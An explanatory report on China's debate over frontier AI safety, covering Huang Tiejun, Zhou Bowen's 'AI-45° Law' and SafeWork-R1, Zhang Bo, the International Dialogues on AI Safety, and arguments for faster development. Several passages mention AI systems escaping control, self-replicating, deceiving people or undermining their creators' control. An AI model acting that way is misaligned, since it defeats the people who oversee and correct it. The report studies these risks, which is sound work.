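# The AI Safety Debate in China: Acceleration, Caution and What They Mean for Talks with the United States

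## What is the debate about, and who takes part in it?

Matt Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that these are the two countries building the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Scientists, officials and company leaders in China disagree about how dangerous these systems could become and whether safety concerns should ever slow their development. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, traced the first public signs of concern among elite Chinese scientists to around 2020 in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024). The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 then made the subject far more prominent.

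The debate is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main severe harms people fear are AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a system. Some Chinese figures want safety work to keep pace with AI's growing abilities, or even want to limit those abilities. Others think slow development is the greater danger for China. These two camps can be called "cautious" and "accelerationist", though few people in China call themselves either.

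### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually suggests systems that fail or escape control, while "AI security" suggests hackers and enemies. A Chinese author can use the single term "AI *anquan*" for a model that resists shutdown, a model that criminals have broken into, or a chatbot that gives answers the Communist Party forbids.

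In 2018, for example, President Xi Jinping said that China must "ensure AI is safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", in the translation given in Sheehan (2023), *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. The word "safe" would make this a call to engineer systems that behave as intended and that people can stop, while "secure" would make it a call for firm state control of the technology. Senior leaders repeated the phrase for years, and Sheehan thought the context favoured the second reading.

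Sometimes the surrounding text narrows the meaning of "safety". In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy, called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan noted that this clause follows food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity in a passage on public safety and disasters, and that the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. So the leaders probably had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It is harder to tell which threats they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the Party's newspaper called for research into "frontier safety technology".

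The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, warns against reading too much agreement into the shared vocabulary. It points to a standard that Chinese regulators issued in 2025, which lists 31 safety and security risks for AI developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standard is strong evidence of what *anquan* means in the rules for chatbots, but it does not settle what the word meant in the plenum document, which used it in the context of disasters.

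The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so English translations can mislead in either direction. When Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version translated the word as "safety and security". Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) uses "security" in its headline, but the interview is about loss of control. Jeffrey Ding, in *ChinAI #343*, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, writes "Safety/Security", which is clumsy but doesn't choose between the two meanings. An English phrase such as "China backs AI safety" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which harm its author had in mind.

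### Three disagreements that people run together

The debate is about how likely AI is to cause severe harm, how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, and whether safety should ever slow development. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others, as the record of Gao Wen shows. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI.

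In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on self-improving AGI, arguing that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In July 2024, at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao said "Development is paramount", according to South China Morning Post reporting relayed by Kanchwala (2026) in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These views are compatible, since a person can believe that uncontrolled AGI would be a catastrophe, that it is far off, and that China should press ahead in the meantime.

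Yi Zeng, a prominent Chinese AI ethicist, told a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). A major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control, but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). That ranking should rise if AGI starts to look closer.

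Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, holds a very different view from Gao on the pace of development. Zhang told Yicai Global in September 2026 that developers should put more effort into testing models and less into extending what they can do. He acknowledged that a country that pauses may see another catch up, but said, "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival."

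### The participants

State bodies write the rules and much of the official guidance:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. A company has to file a model with the CAC before it can legally launch it in China.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC. It publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to risks and countermeasures. Research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped to write the 2025 version, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.
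- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It also tests Chinese models, but Ding, in *ChinAI #351*, found that it anonymises most of the results it reports.
- Among the other ministries, Science and Technology deals with research and early ethical principles, and Public Security, which runs the police, has co-signed several AI regulations.

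Laboratories and universities supply most of the scientific voices:

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory that Zhang founded in 2018, hosted a full-day forum on frontier AI safety in June 2023.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, is one of the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research. Its director is Zhou Bowen.
- Tsinghua University in Beijing is home to Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and to Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

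The companies build the frontier models, and they are not a small group. *Red Lines*, a US study of Chinese AI as a national security threat, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify (*Red Lines* (2026) treats that openness as part of the threat). Five companies matter most here:

- DeepSeek startled financial markets with its R1 model in January 2025. Within weeks its chief executive was meeting Xi and Premier Li Qiang, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts.
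- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. In 2024 it became the first Chinese company to sign an international set of frontier safety commitments, at a summit in Seoul.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba, the online retail group, makes the Qwen models. Users have downloaded them nearly a billion times, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).
- ByteDance, which developed TikTok, also builds large AI models.

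Much of what English-language readers know about this debate comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that both reports on the debate and takes part in it. It promotes AI safety, rates the risks of frontier models and hosts a safety forum at WAIC. It also publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and a yearly report on the field. The *China x AI Reference list* (2025), an English reading list by Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, repeatedly refers readers to Concordia AI's reports. Gabriel Wagner, one of the list's compilers, now writes the newsletter.

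This does not make the reporting wrong. Concordia AI also covers findings that do little to support its cause, such as the think tank's low ranking of loss of control. Its selection of material is more likely to mislead, because a newsletter about safety collects statements about safety. Someone who reads only that newsletter will probably overestimate how much Chinese officials and engineers talk about the subject. Carnegie, the China Media Project and Ding offer a partial check on this. The *China AI Bulletin* is less useful as a check because its publisher, the Safe AI Forum, also works on extreme AI risks.

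### How expert ideas reach policy

Professors and laboratory directors matter in this debate because they can influence the rules. Sheehan's 2023 paper describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. In the second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology define what sort of problem it is. In the third, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions. In the fourth, the ministries and regulators turn some of those ideas into rules. A proposal may move back and forth between the layers several times.

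Two of Sheehan's cases illustrate this process. The technology company Tencent disliked the word "deepfakes" and promoted the blander "deep synthesis", which became part of the title of the 2022 regulation. Journalists and academics documented how algorithms drove food delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms gained protections for workers.

The best example for frontier AI is the demand that AI always remain under human control. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan, made this demand in September 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contained nearly the same words. This does not prove that the committee persuaded Xi, but it shows that language from an advisory paper can become the leadership's own about two years later.

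Academics have an advantage over executives in this debate. Sheehan notes that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape public debate. Experts and officials also sit on the same committees. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen chairs a working group that first met in March 2026, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the national computer emergency centre, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre.

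The freedom to argue has limits. Few participants will contradict Party ideology, and nobody will get far with a proposal that Xi has rejected. Sheehan's account dates from 2023, when Xi showed no sign of managing AI rules in detail. Xi has since become more visibly involved, attending WAIC for the first time in July 2026, so the experts may have less freedom now.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

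In late 2026 the best Chinese models are roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American by that measure, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. More recent figures are near the low end of that range. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that the best open-weight models from any country have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A Mozilla report gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

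Other measures of the gap are percentages, which vary by test and do not convert neatly into months. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and a "record-low" 6% in June. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%. The fall within Bloomberg's series is more informative than any single figure.

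Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how close the race has become. In August it ranked third on one index, behind two Claude models from the US company Anthropic. Moonshot claimed rough parity with the best American systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire countered that claim with a joint assessment by the US and British governments.

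The gap in turn affects the debate. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how China views its own technological and economic position. A shortage of advanced chips also affects safety work directly. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) counts safety evaluation, along with training, among the activities that have to compete for chips.

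### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The State Council issues a national AI plan that aims for world leadership by 2030. | Sheehan |
| September 2021 | A government expert committee publishes ethical norms that call for human control of AI. | Sheehan |
| October 2023 | Xi introduces the Global AI Governance Initiative. Weeks later China signs the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in Britain. | Sheehan |
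| July 2024 | The Third Plenum calls for oversight of AI *anquan*. | Sheehan |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1. | Carnegie Endowment |
| September 2025 | TC260 publishes version 2.0 of its framework, with more on weapons misuse and loss of control. | Sheehan and Singer |
| May 2026 | Xi and US President Donald Trump meet in Beijing, and the two countries agree to open a government dialogue on AI. | Sheehan |
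| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, and Xi attends WAIC for the first time. | Chatham House, Concordia AI |
| September 2026 | TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its framework. Xi and Trump meet in Washington. | Concordia AI, Kanchwala |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen hosts the APEC summit of Pacific economies, apparently without a follow-up meeting on AI between the US treasury secretary and China's vice-premier. | Kanchwala |

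## What do the Chinese scientists who urge caution say?

Several of the Chinese scientists who worry about advanced AI also run institutions that build it. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhang Bo, an older colleague, helped establish AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers the three men's papers, speeches and interviews, most of them in Chinese. All three think that machines more intelligent than people could escape control, but they propose quite different remedies, and some of their writing is vague.

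### Huang Tiejun: build stronger shields

Huang, who is also a professor at Peking University, wrote about superhuman machines long before ChatGPT. In a 2015 essay he described a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to making one, whether engineers copied the brain physically or simulated it. Such a machine could run without rest, cooperate with others at any scale and repeatedly improve itself. Huang thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

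He was hopeful about what would follow, suggesting that a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity and that people might merge into its evolution. He admitted that this could be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

By 2021 he was writing about the dangers in more detail. With six co-authors he published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI. The authors trace the risk to three sources:

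- People cannot see how a model reaches its answers.
- Algorithms and hardware are unreliable.
- A system might develop a "consciousness" that people cannot control.

Western researchers had already divided the problem in roughly this way, into checking what a system is doing, keeping it reliable under difficult conditions and giving it the right goals. Huang and his co-authors also propose familiar remedies: a better understanding of AI systems, methods to align and control them, and common standards for how developers design, train and secure them.

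The paper is inconsistent in its details. As Logogram points out, it uses "consciousness" in two incompatible ways. In one passage, consciousness is something AGI ought to develop because it would help a system learn as people do. Elsewhere, it is the dangerous quality that lets a system evade control. The paper also proposes evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by trial and selection, as a "feasible route" to human values, but in the next paragraph it calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only a full emulation of the human brain would work. The paper is good evidence that senior Chinese researchers had identified the control problem by 2021, but not that they had a plan for it.

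In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In a mid-2025 interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

In the same interview, Huang argued against slowing AI down. Asked whether it was contradictory to push both capability and safety, he replied that one should not blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. (The Chinese word for "contradiction" is literally "spear-shield".) He gave no sign of regretting his signature. Logogram remarks that a six-month pause would not reduce existing AI capability but would certainly interrupt work to improve it.

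The shield argument is strongest for misuse. AI can make hackers more dangerous, but defenders can also use it to find and repair weaknesses first. The argument is weaker for loss of control, where the threat comes from the system itself and developers have to build the protection into the same system they are making more powerful. Huang has also distinguished sudden dangers, like the first atomic bomb, from slow ones, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. Protection against slow harms is harder to organise because no single moment alarms everyone.

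Defences against AI risks also cost money. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted that anyone would manage it. Logogram finds that his own institute, the Beijing Academy, "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research".

### Zhou Bowen and the 45-degree line

Zhou came to the subject later and has put more resources into it. He spent over a decade at IBM in the United States, then led AI work at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, before taking over Shanghai AI Laboratory. At WAIC in July 2024 he proposed what he calls the "AI-45° Law". *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, set it out that December.

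The paper plots AI development on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Ideally, AI would follow a 45-degree line, with every gain in capability matched by an equal gain in safety. The paper argues that capability has advanced much faster than safety, leaving the field far below the line, and calls the result "crippled AI". Developers mostly wait until a model exists, then look for its weaknesses and patch them, but the patches are limited. Staged attacks on a model reveal only some of its flaws, people can strip out the watermarks that identify AI-generated text, and guardrails added afterwards often make a model less useful.

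The region below the diagonal contains two further boundaries. The "yellow line" is an early warning. A model needs only basic tests until its capabilities cross this line, after which it needs much stricter assurance. The "red line" marks potentially irreversible catastrophe and lies towards the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. The specific red lines come from an international statement by scientists, which says that AI should not replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people.

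They present the yellow line as an extension of the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic. The graph probably also draws on foreign work. Logogram notes that Zhou gave his speech soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published a similar chart with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other.

The graph illustrates the problem clearly but is much less useful as a rule, because capability and safety have no common unit. Anyone who plots them has to choose a scale for each axis, and that choice decides whether a model sits above or below the diagonal. Yang and colleagues allow some deviation "within a defined range" but don't define the range. They also don't say whether a laboratory that falls below the diagonal should speed up safety work or slow down everything else, which people in this debate disagree about.

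*R²AI* (2025), a later paper from Zhou's circle, makes the law sound less restrictive. It says that temporary dips below the line are tolerable and persistent ones raise the risk of catastrophe, but that a rise above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation", which implies that a developer can be too safe. This may be part of the law's appeal to officials. At WAIC in 2025, a representative of China's main economic planning agency praised it as a leading example of Chinese thinking about frontier safety.

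Zhou does not seem to think the industry has moved much closer to the diagonal. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he was still complaining in the CAC's official magazine that companies build models first and add guardrails later, and that he wrote that China must stop treating safety as an afterthought.

### The Causal Ladder

Yang and colleagues offer a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" to show how AI might get back to the diagonal. They borrow its structure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorting safety techniques in the order of his three steps of causal reasoning: noticing that things go together, predicting what happens if one intervenes, and imagining what would have happened otherwise.

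At the bottom layer, **approximate alignment**, a model learns human values as patterns in data. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers or use "machine unlearning" to remove the influence of particular data, such as private information. The resulting fit to human values is rough and may fail in unfamiliar situations.

At the middle layer, **Intervenable**, people or other AI systems can inspect a model's reasoning and correct it. The authors include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer; mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behaviour to its internal parts; and scalable oversight, which attempts to supervise work that people cannot easily check unaided. The authors think this layer will need new architectures because most current models are so opaque.

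On the top layer, **Reflectable**, a system examines its decisions and estimates what would have happened had it chosen differently. This requires a model of the world that predicts the effects of its actions, and a way to reflect on and revise its values. Several systems might also check one another.

The authors then define five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The higher the level, the more safety depends on the Reflectable layer. In late 2024 they placed models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen at the first level. They placed only OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, at the second, because it checked its reasoning against safety policies before answering. In July 2025 Zhou presented a related scale for AGI, from L1 to L5, at WAIC. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an L4 system, or "Architect", would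 outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou argued that it would need "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to be safe.

Some of the sorting is odd. Logogram asks why unlearning and human feedback belong on different layers, since both often consist of training a model away from unwanted behaviour. Scalable oversight is also more a research goal than a method anyone can apply today. Logogram concludes that the ladder points to areas of research that could help but is not a detailed plan.

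The top of the ladder has a deeper problem, because a system's reflection on its own values is reassuring only if it is honest, and the paper itself lists deception as a red line. The paper calls for external checks as well as internal ones. But its discussion of governance is a short list of challenges, such as managing AI over its whole life cycle and balancing the interests of different groups, and it doesn't say who would enforce a red line.

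### What SafeWork-R1 tested

Zhou's laboratory has at least tried to put the law into practice. He describes the aim as a shift from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", and SafeWork-R1 is the main demonstration. The laboratory's researchers took Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images, and gave it four further stages of training, which they describe in *SafeWork-R1* (2025):

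1. The model studied worked examples of long step-by-step reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for general ability, and then for safety, values, knowledge and general ability together.
3. A further round rewarded shorter reasoning, on the theory that a model that rambles has more chances to go wrong.
4. Finally, it learned to search outside sources and to weigh what it found against what it already knew.

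During this training, separate AI models called "verifiers" judged the answers. Human annotators had sorted sample answers for the safety verifier into six groups, including "unnecessary refusal". Including that group was a sensible precaution, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

SafeWork-R1 improved on the original model by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks. It also beat GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, two leading American models of the time. It gained 13.45% on seven tests of general ability. Other researchers have found that safety training can make a model worse at reasoning, an effect they call a "safety tax", but SafeWork-R1 showed no sign of one. These results are evidence for Zhou's claim that safety and capability can rise together.

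This evidence concerns a fairly mild kind of safety, however. In one of the laboratory's own examples, a user attaches a picture of someone doing a trick in a city and asks how to improve their balance on a snowboard. The model gives the advice, then adds that the user should wear a helmet and make sure the area is safe and legal. The answer is good, but it has little to do with a system that copies itself or deceives its developers. The researchers say they use "safety" as an umbrella term that includes values and trustworthiness. One of their four headline tests, FLAMES, comes from the laboratory itself and covers Chinese values such as harmony, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

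The gains may also be partly due to the training data, because the researchers chose the safety verifier's risk categories to be consistent with the benchmarks. They also report that SafeWork-R1 "never" used deceptive strategies in a trial with human users. They based this on a software analysis of the language in ordinary conversations, which gave the model no particular reason to deceive anyone. The study had 237 valid samples.

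The results also show how imprecise the 45-degree image is. A line plotting the two average gains against each other would rise at about 74 degrees, but the two percentages come from different tests, so neither that angle nor a 45-degree one would mean anything.

Logogram objects that SafeWork-R1 is not really "safe by design", a phrase that usually refers to new architectures or mathematical guarantees. SafeWork-R1 was trained in much the same way as an ordinary frontier model. Other parts of the SafeWork programme look more ambitious. One project tries to prove formally that AI-written code is correct, and the state outlet Xinhua Silk Road presents it as a sign that the law is moving towards "practical application". The part most relevant to Zhou's red lines is a risk management framework that his laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. It sets warning thresholds for cyberattacks, biological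 and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and the laboratory has tested 18 models against them.

### Zhang Bo: control is already slipping

Zhang Bo worries about the weaknesses of current AI. He divides AI into three generations. The first followed rules written by experts and was rigid and limited. The second learns from data and is far more capable, but it is fragile and hard to explain or control. Zhang wants a "third generation" that combines the two, drawing on knowledge as well as data, algorithms and computing power.

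In 2022, at an internet conference in Wuzhen, Zhang said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence. Instead, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard it is to control neural networks, not claiming that AI had escaped, and the harms he had in mind were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. At the time, he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons.

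Zhang has gone further on other occasions, warning that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves and that such machines "should be restricted and regulated". He recommends law and public pressure to deal with deliberate misuse. For accidents, he wants rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

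Zhang disagrees with Zhou on one point. He sees a built-in tension between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent and so cannot obey people completely. If he is right, then at high levels of capability, progress along one axis of Zhou's graph makes progress along the other harder. SafeWork-R1 does not settle this, because a model that answers questions has very little freedom.

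### Joint statements and the scientists who signed them

Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, has often argued for caution jointly with foreign colleagues, as have the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua. In 2024 all three and the Canadian AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote an article in the journal *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI.

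Their earlier proposals would have set aside a share of AI funding or researchers for safety. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports that Zhang Ya-Qin called in November 2023 for at least 10% of AI capital to go to safety. Lee Kai-Fu, who had just launched an AI start-up, wanted one-fifth of researchers to work on it. Yao and Xue signed an international call for it to receive a third of all AI research and development funding. These targets vary widely, from a tenth to a third, but they are easy to check, unlike the 45-degree line.

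Since 2023 the main venue for such statements has been the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. Each of the meetings in 2024 and 2025 produced a text:

- **Beijing, March 2024.** The participants agreed on the five red lines that Yang and colleagues later adopted, and called for rules and technical methods to keep AI from crossing them.
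- **Venice, September 2024.** They argued that the world should treat AI safety as a global public good, because the risks cross borders.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** The "Shanghai Consensus" called for developers to give assurances of safety, for red lines that countries can verify, and for research into AI that is safe by design.

An article on the Chinese portal NetEase gives more detail on the Shanghai text. Before release, frontier models would have to pass safety evaluations, some of them run by third parties. People would have to be able to switch a model off at any time. A permanent global body would oversee the limits on development.

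The Shanghai text is also more urgent. Concordia AI notes that earlier statements placed the dangers largely in the future, while this one says some current systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Yao and Xue signed it, as did Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun; and research scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed, so the organization's account of a growing consensus comes from a participant.

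In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the Chinese signatories. Unlike the pause letter that Huang signed in 2023, the statement sets no time limit.

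In July 2026, Xue and Zhou joined Bengio at Concordia AI's safety forum at WAIC, where topics included open-weight models and self-improving AI.

Zeng Yi, who voiced doubts about superintelligence on the 2026 panel with Bernie Sanders, has focused on international institutions. He and colleagues from his Beijing institute contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Concordia AI reports that an expert committee of the same conference has proposed putting the United Nations at the centre of managing frontier risks, with cross-border evaluations, early warnings and emergency plans.

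### Where they disagree

Huang has given the clearest forecast. In 2024 he predicted that in 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, and much faster, which is close to the date he had in mind in 2015. Others have nearer worries. The signatories of the Shanghai Consensus were alarmed by systems that already existed in 2025. At WAIC that July, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, said that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement, and that once it controlled its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI three months earlier.

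How soon someone expects AGI affects which remedies make sense to them. If AGI is 20 years away, there is time to fund defences, design a third generation of AI or develop a ladder of techniques, most of which do not exist yet. Someone who expects self-improving AI within a few years has less reason to rely on these and more reason to want a limit that governments could enforce soon.

The scientists also differ over whether safety work can keep up without a slowdown. Huang's present view and Zhou's law both assume that it can, given enough effort. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have backed a ban that would stay in place if it cannot. The two positions are fairly close for now, since the ban covers only superintelligence and a signatory can keep building less powerful systems. They would diverge sharply if a laboratory found that its next model might be superintelligent and its safety methods were not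 ready. The superintelligence statement calls for the laboratory to stop in that case, while Zhou's graph would show only that something had gone wrong.

The pause letter and the superintelligence statement address developers everywhere, not just those in China, and the Shanghai Consensus calls for limits that countries can verify. A Chinese scientist can therefore sign any of them without accepting that China should fall further behind the United States.

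### How much safety research China publishes

Concordia AI has counted Chinese papers on frontier AI safety since 2023. The monthly numbers have risen steeply:

| Period | Papers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 on average | Concordia AI |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | Concordia AI |
| June 2025 | About 36 | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | EconoTimes |

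The two latest figures come from Concordia AI's July 2026 report, as cited in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). They are single-month counts, so they are noisier than the earlier averages, but an increase from 6 to 57 is far too large to be noise.

The number of safety papers depends heavily on what counts as one. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI included papers and preprints with a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors, but only if they studied large models or AI for scientific research. This leaves out a lot of safety work on smaller models. But the report covers a broad range of topics, including alignment, resistance to attack, tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability, as well as watermarks and deepfake detection, which have little to do with loss of control. In 2024 alignment was the most common topic, and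 few papers tried to explain how frontier models work internally.

Some newer work deals directly with severe risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists papers on safer AI models for designing proteins and on how readily AI agents replicate themselves.

The count alone cannot show whether safety is catching up with capability, as Zhou's law requires. That also depends on how quickly other Chinese AI research has grown and how good the safety papers are. Concordia AI's 2024 report looked for signs of quality. It identified 11 "key" research groups, defined as those with a senior researcher who had guided at least three frontier safety papers. In eight of them, such a researcher had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked among the most cited 2% in their field. But these honours were for the researchers' work in general, not for their safety papers.

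By July 2026 the number of key groups had risen to 28, 20 of them at universities. Zhou's institution, Shanghai AI Laboratory, had co-authored roughly one paper in ten, which is a large share of the field's work but not most of it.

AI safety research in China remains short of funding. In early 2024 Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone that safety took up less than 30% of his working time, partly because he could not find enough funding. According to Concordia AI, the state had not yet made any major investment in safety research at that point. In October 2026 Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China had "basically no money". EconoTimes found no figures to confirm or refute this. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but nobody has published how much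 of it went to AI safety.

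## What do those who want faster development say?

People who call for faster AI development in China want different things to speed up. A few company founders want machines that match human intelligence. Most officials, economists and executives want factories, hospitals and offices to use more of the AI that already exists. Both groups think China has more to lose by moving slowly than by moving quickly. Few of them reject safety rules, and some people who sound like accelerationists in headlines express quite different views in their own words.

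### Falling behind as the greatest danger

Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, rejected the Future of Life Institute's pause letter as soon as it appeared in March 2023. "The greatest risk to security is the lack of development," he said, according to Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). Zhou expected models like GPT-4 to start an industrial revolution more important than the internet. He thought they would make nations more competitive by raising productivity, so China had to catch up. Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher in Shanghai, opposed the letter because he believed civilisation should be able to move forward.

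American sanctions make this argument more persuasive in China than it might be elsewhere, because a country that cannot rely on buying a technology has a good reason to build it. Since 2018 Washington has acted against the technology companies ZTE and Huawei and restricted sales of advanced chips. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and contributed to the Asia Society report on WAIC 2026, writes that this pressure forced Beijing to rethink its technology priorities.

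Yin Hejun, the science minister, has also written that "development is the greatest security", in an essay for the CAC's magazine that looks back on Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Yin called AI the "largest variable" in national competitiveness. But in the same essay Yin called for "equal emphasis on development and governance" and supported work on AI ethics, so Yin is more a defender of the official balance than an accelerationist.

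The slogan also appears in debates that have little to do with AI. In the South China Morning Post, Wong quotes the economist Zhang Ming as saying that "development provides the greatest security". Zhang was warning against letting rivalry with the United States distract China from economic growth, so the remark is not evidence of his views on advanced AI.

Wang Yi, the foreign minister, gave a good short reply in March 2024, when he said that "brakes should be checked before setting off". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, he wanted developers to assess risks, make AI easier to understand and predict, and keep it under human control. He also attacked American technology restrictions in the same remarks, so he wanted these precautions even though he accepted that rivals were trying to hold China back. Catching up would make China less dependent on foreign technology, but it would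 not protect the country from accidents with its own technology.

Zhou's second reason for dismissing the letter was that Chinese companies would need about two years to reach GPT-4's level. "It's too early to worry about the risks," he said. This argument was reasonable when China was well behind the frontier, but it is much weaker now that the gap is down to months.

### A "new productive force"

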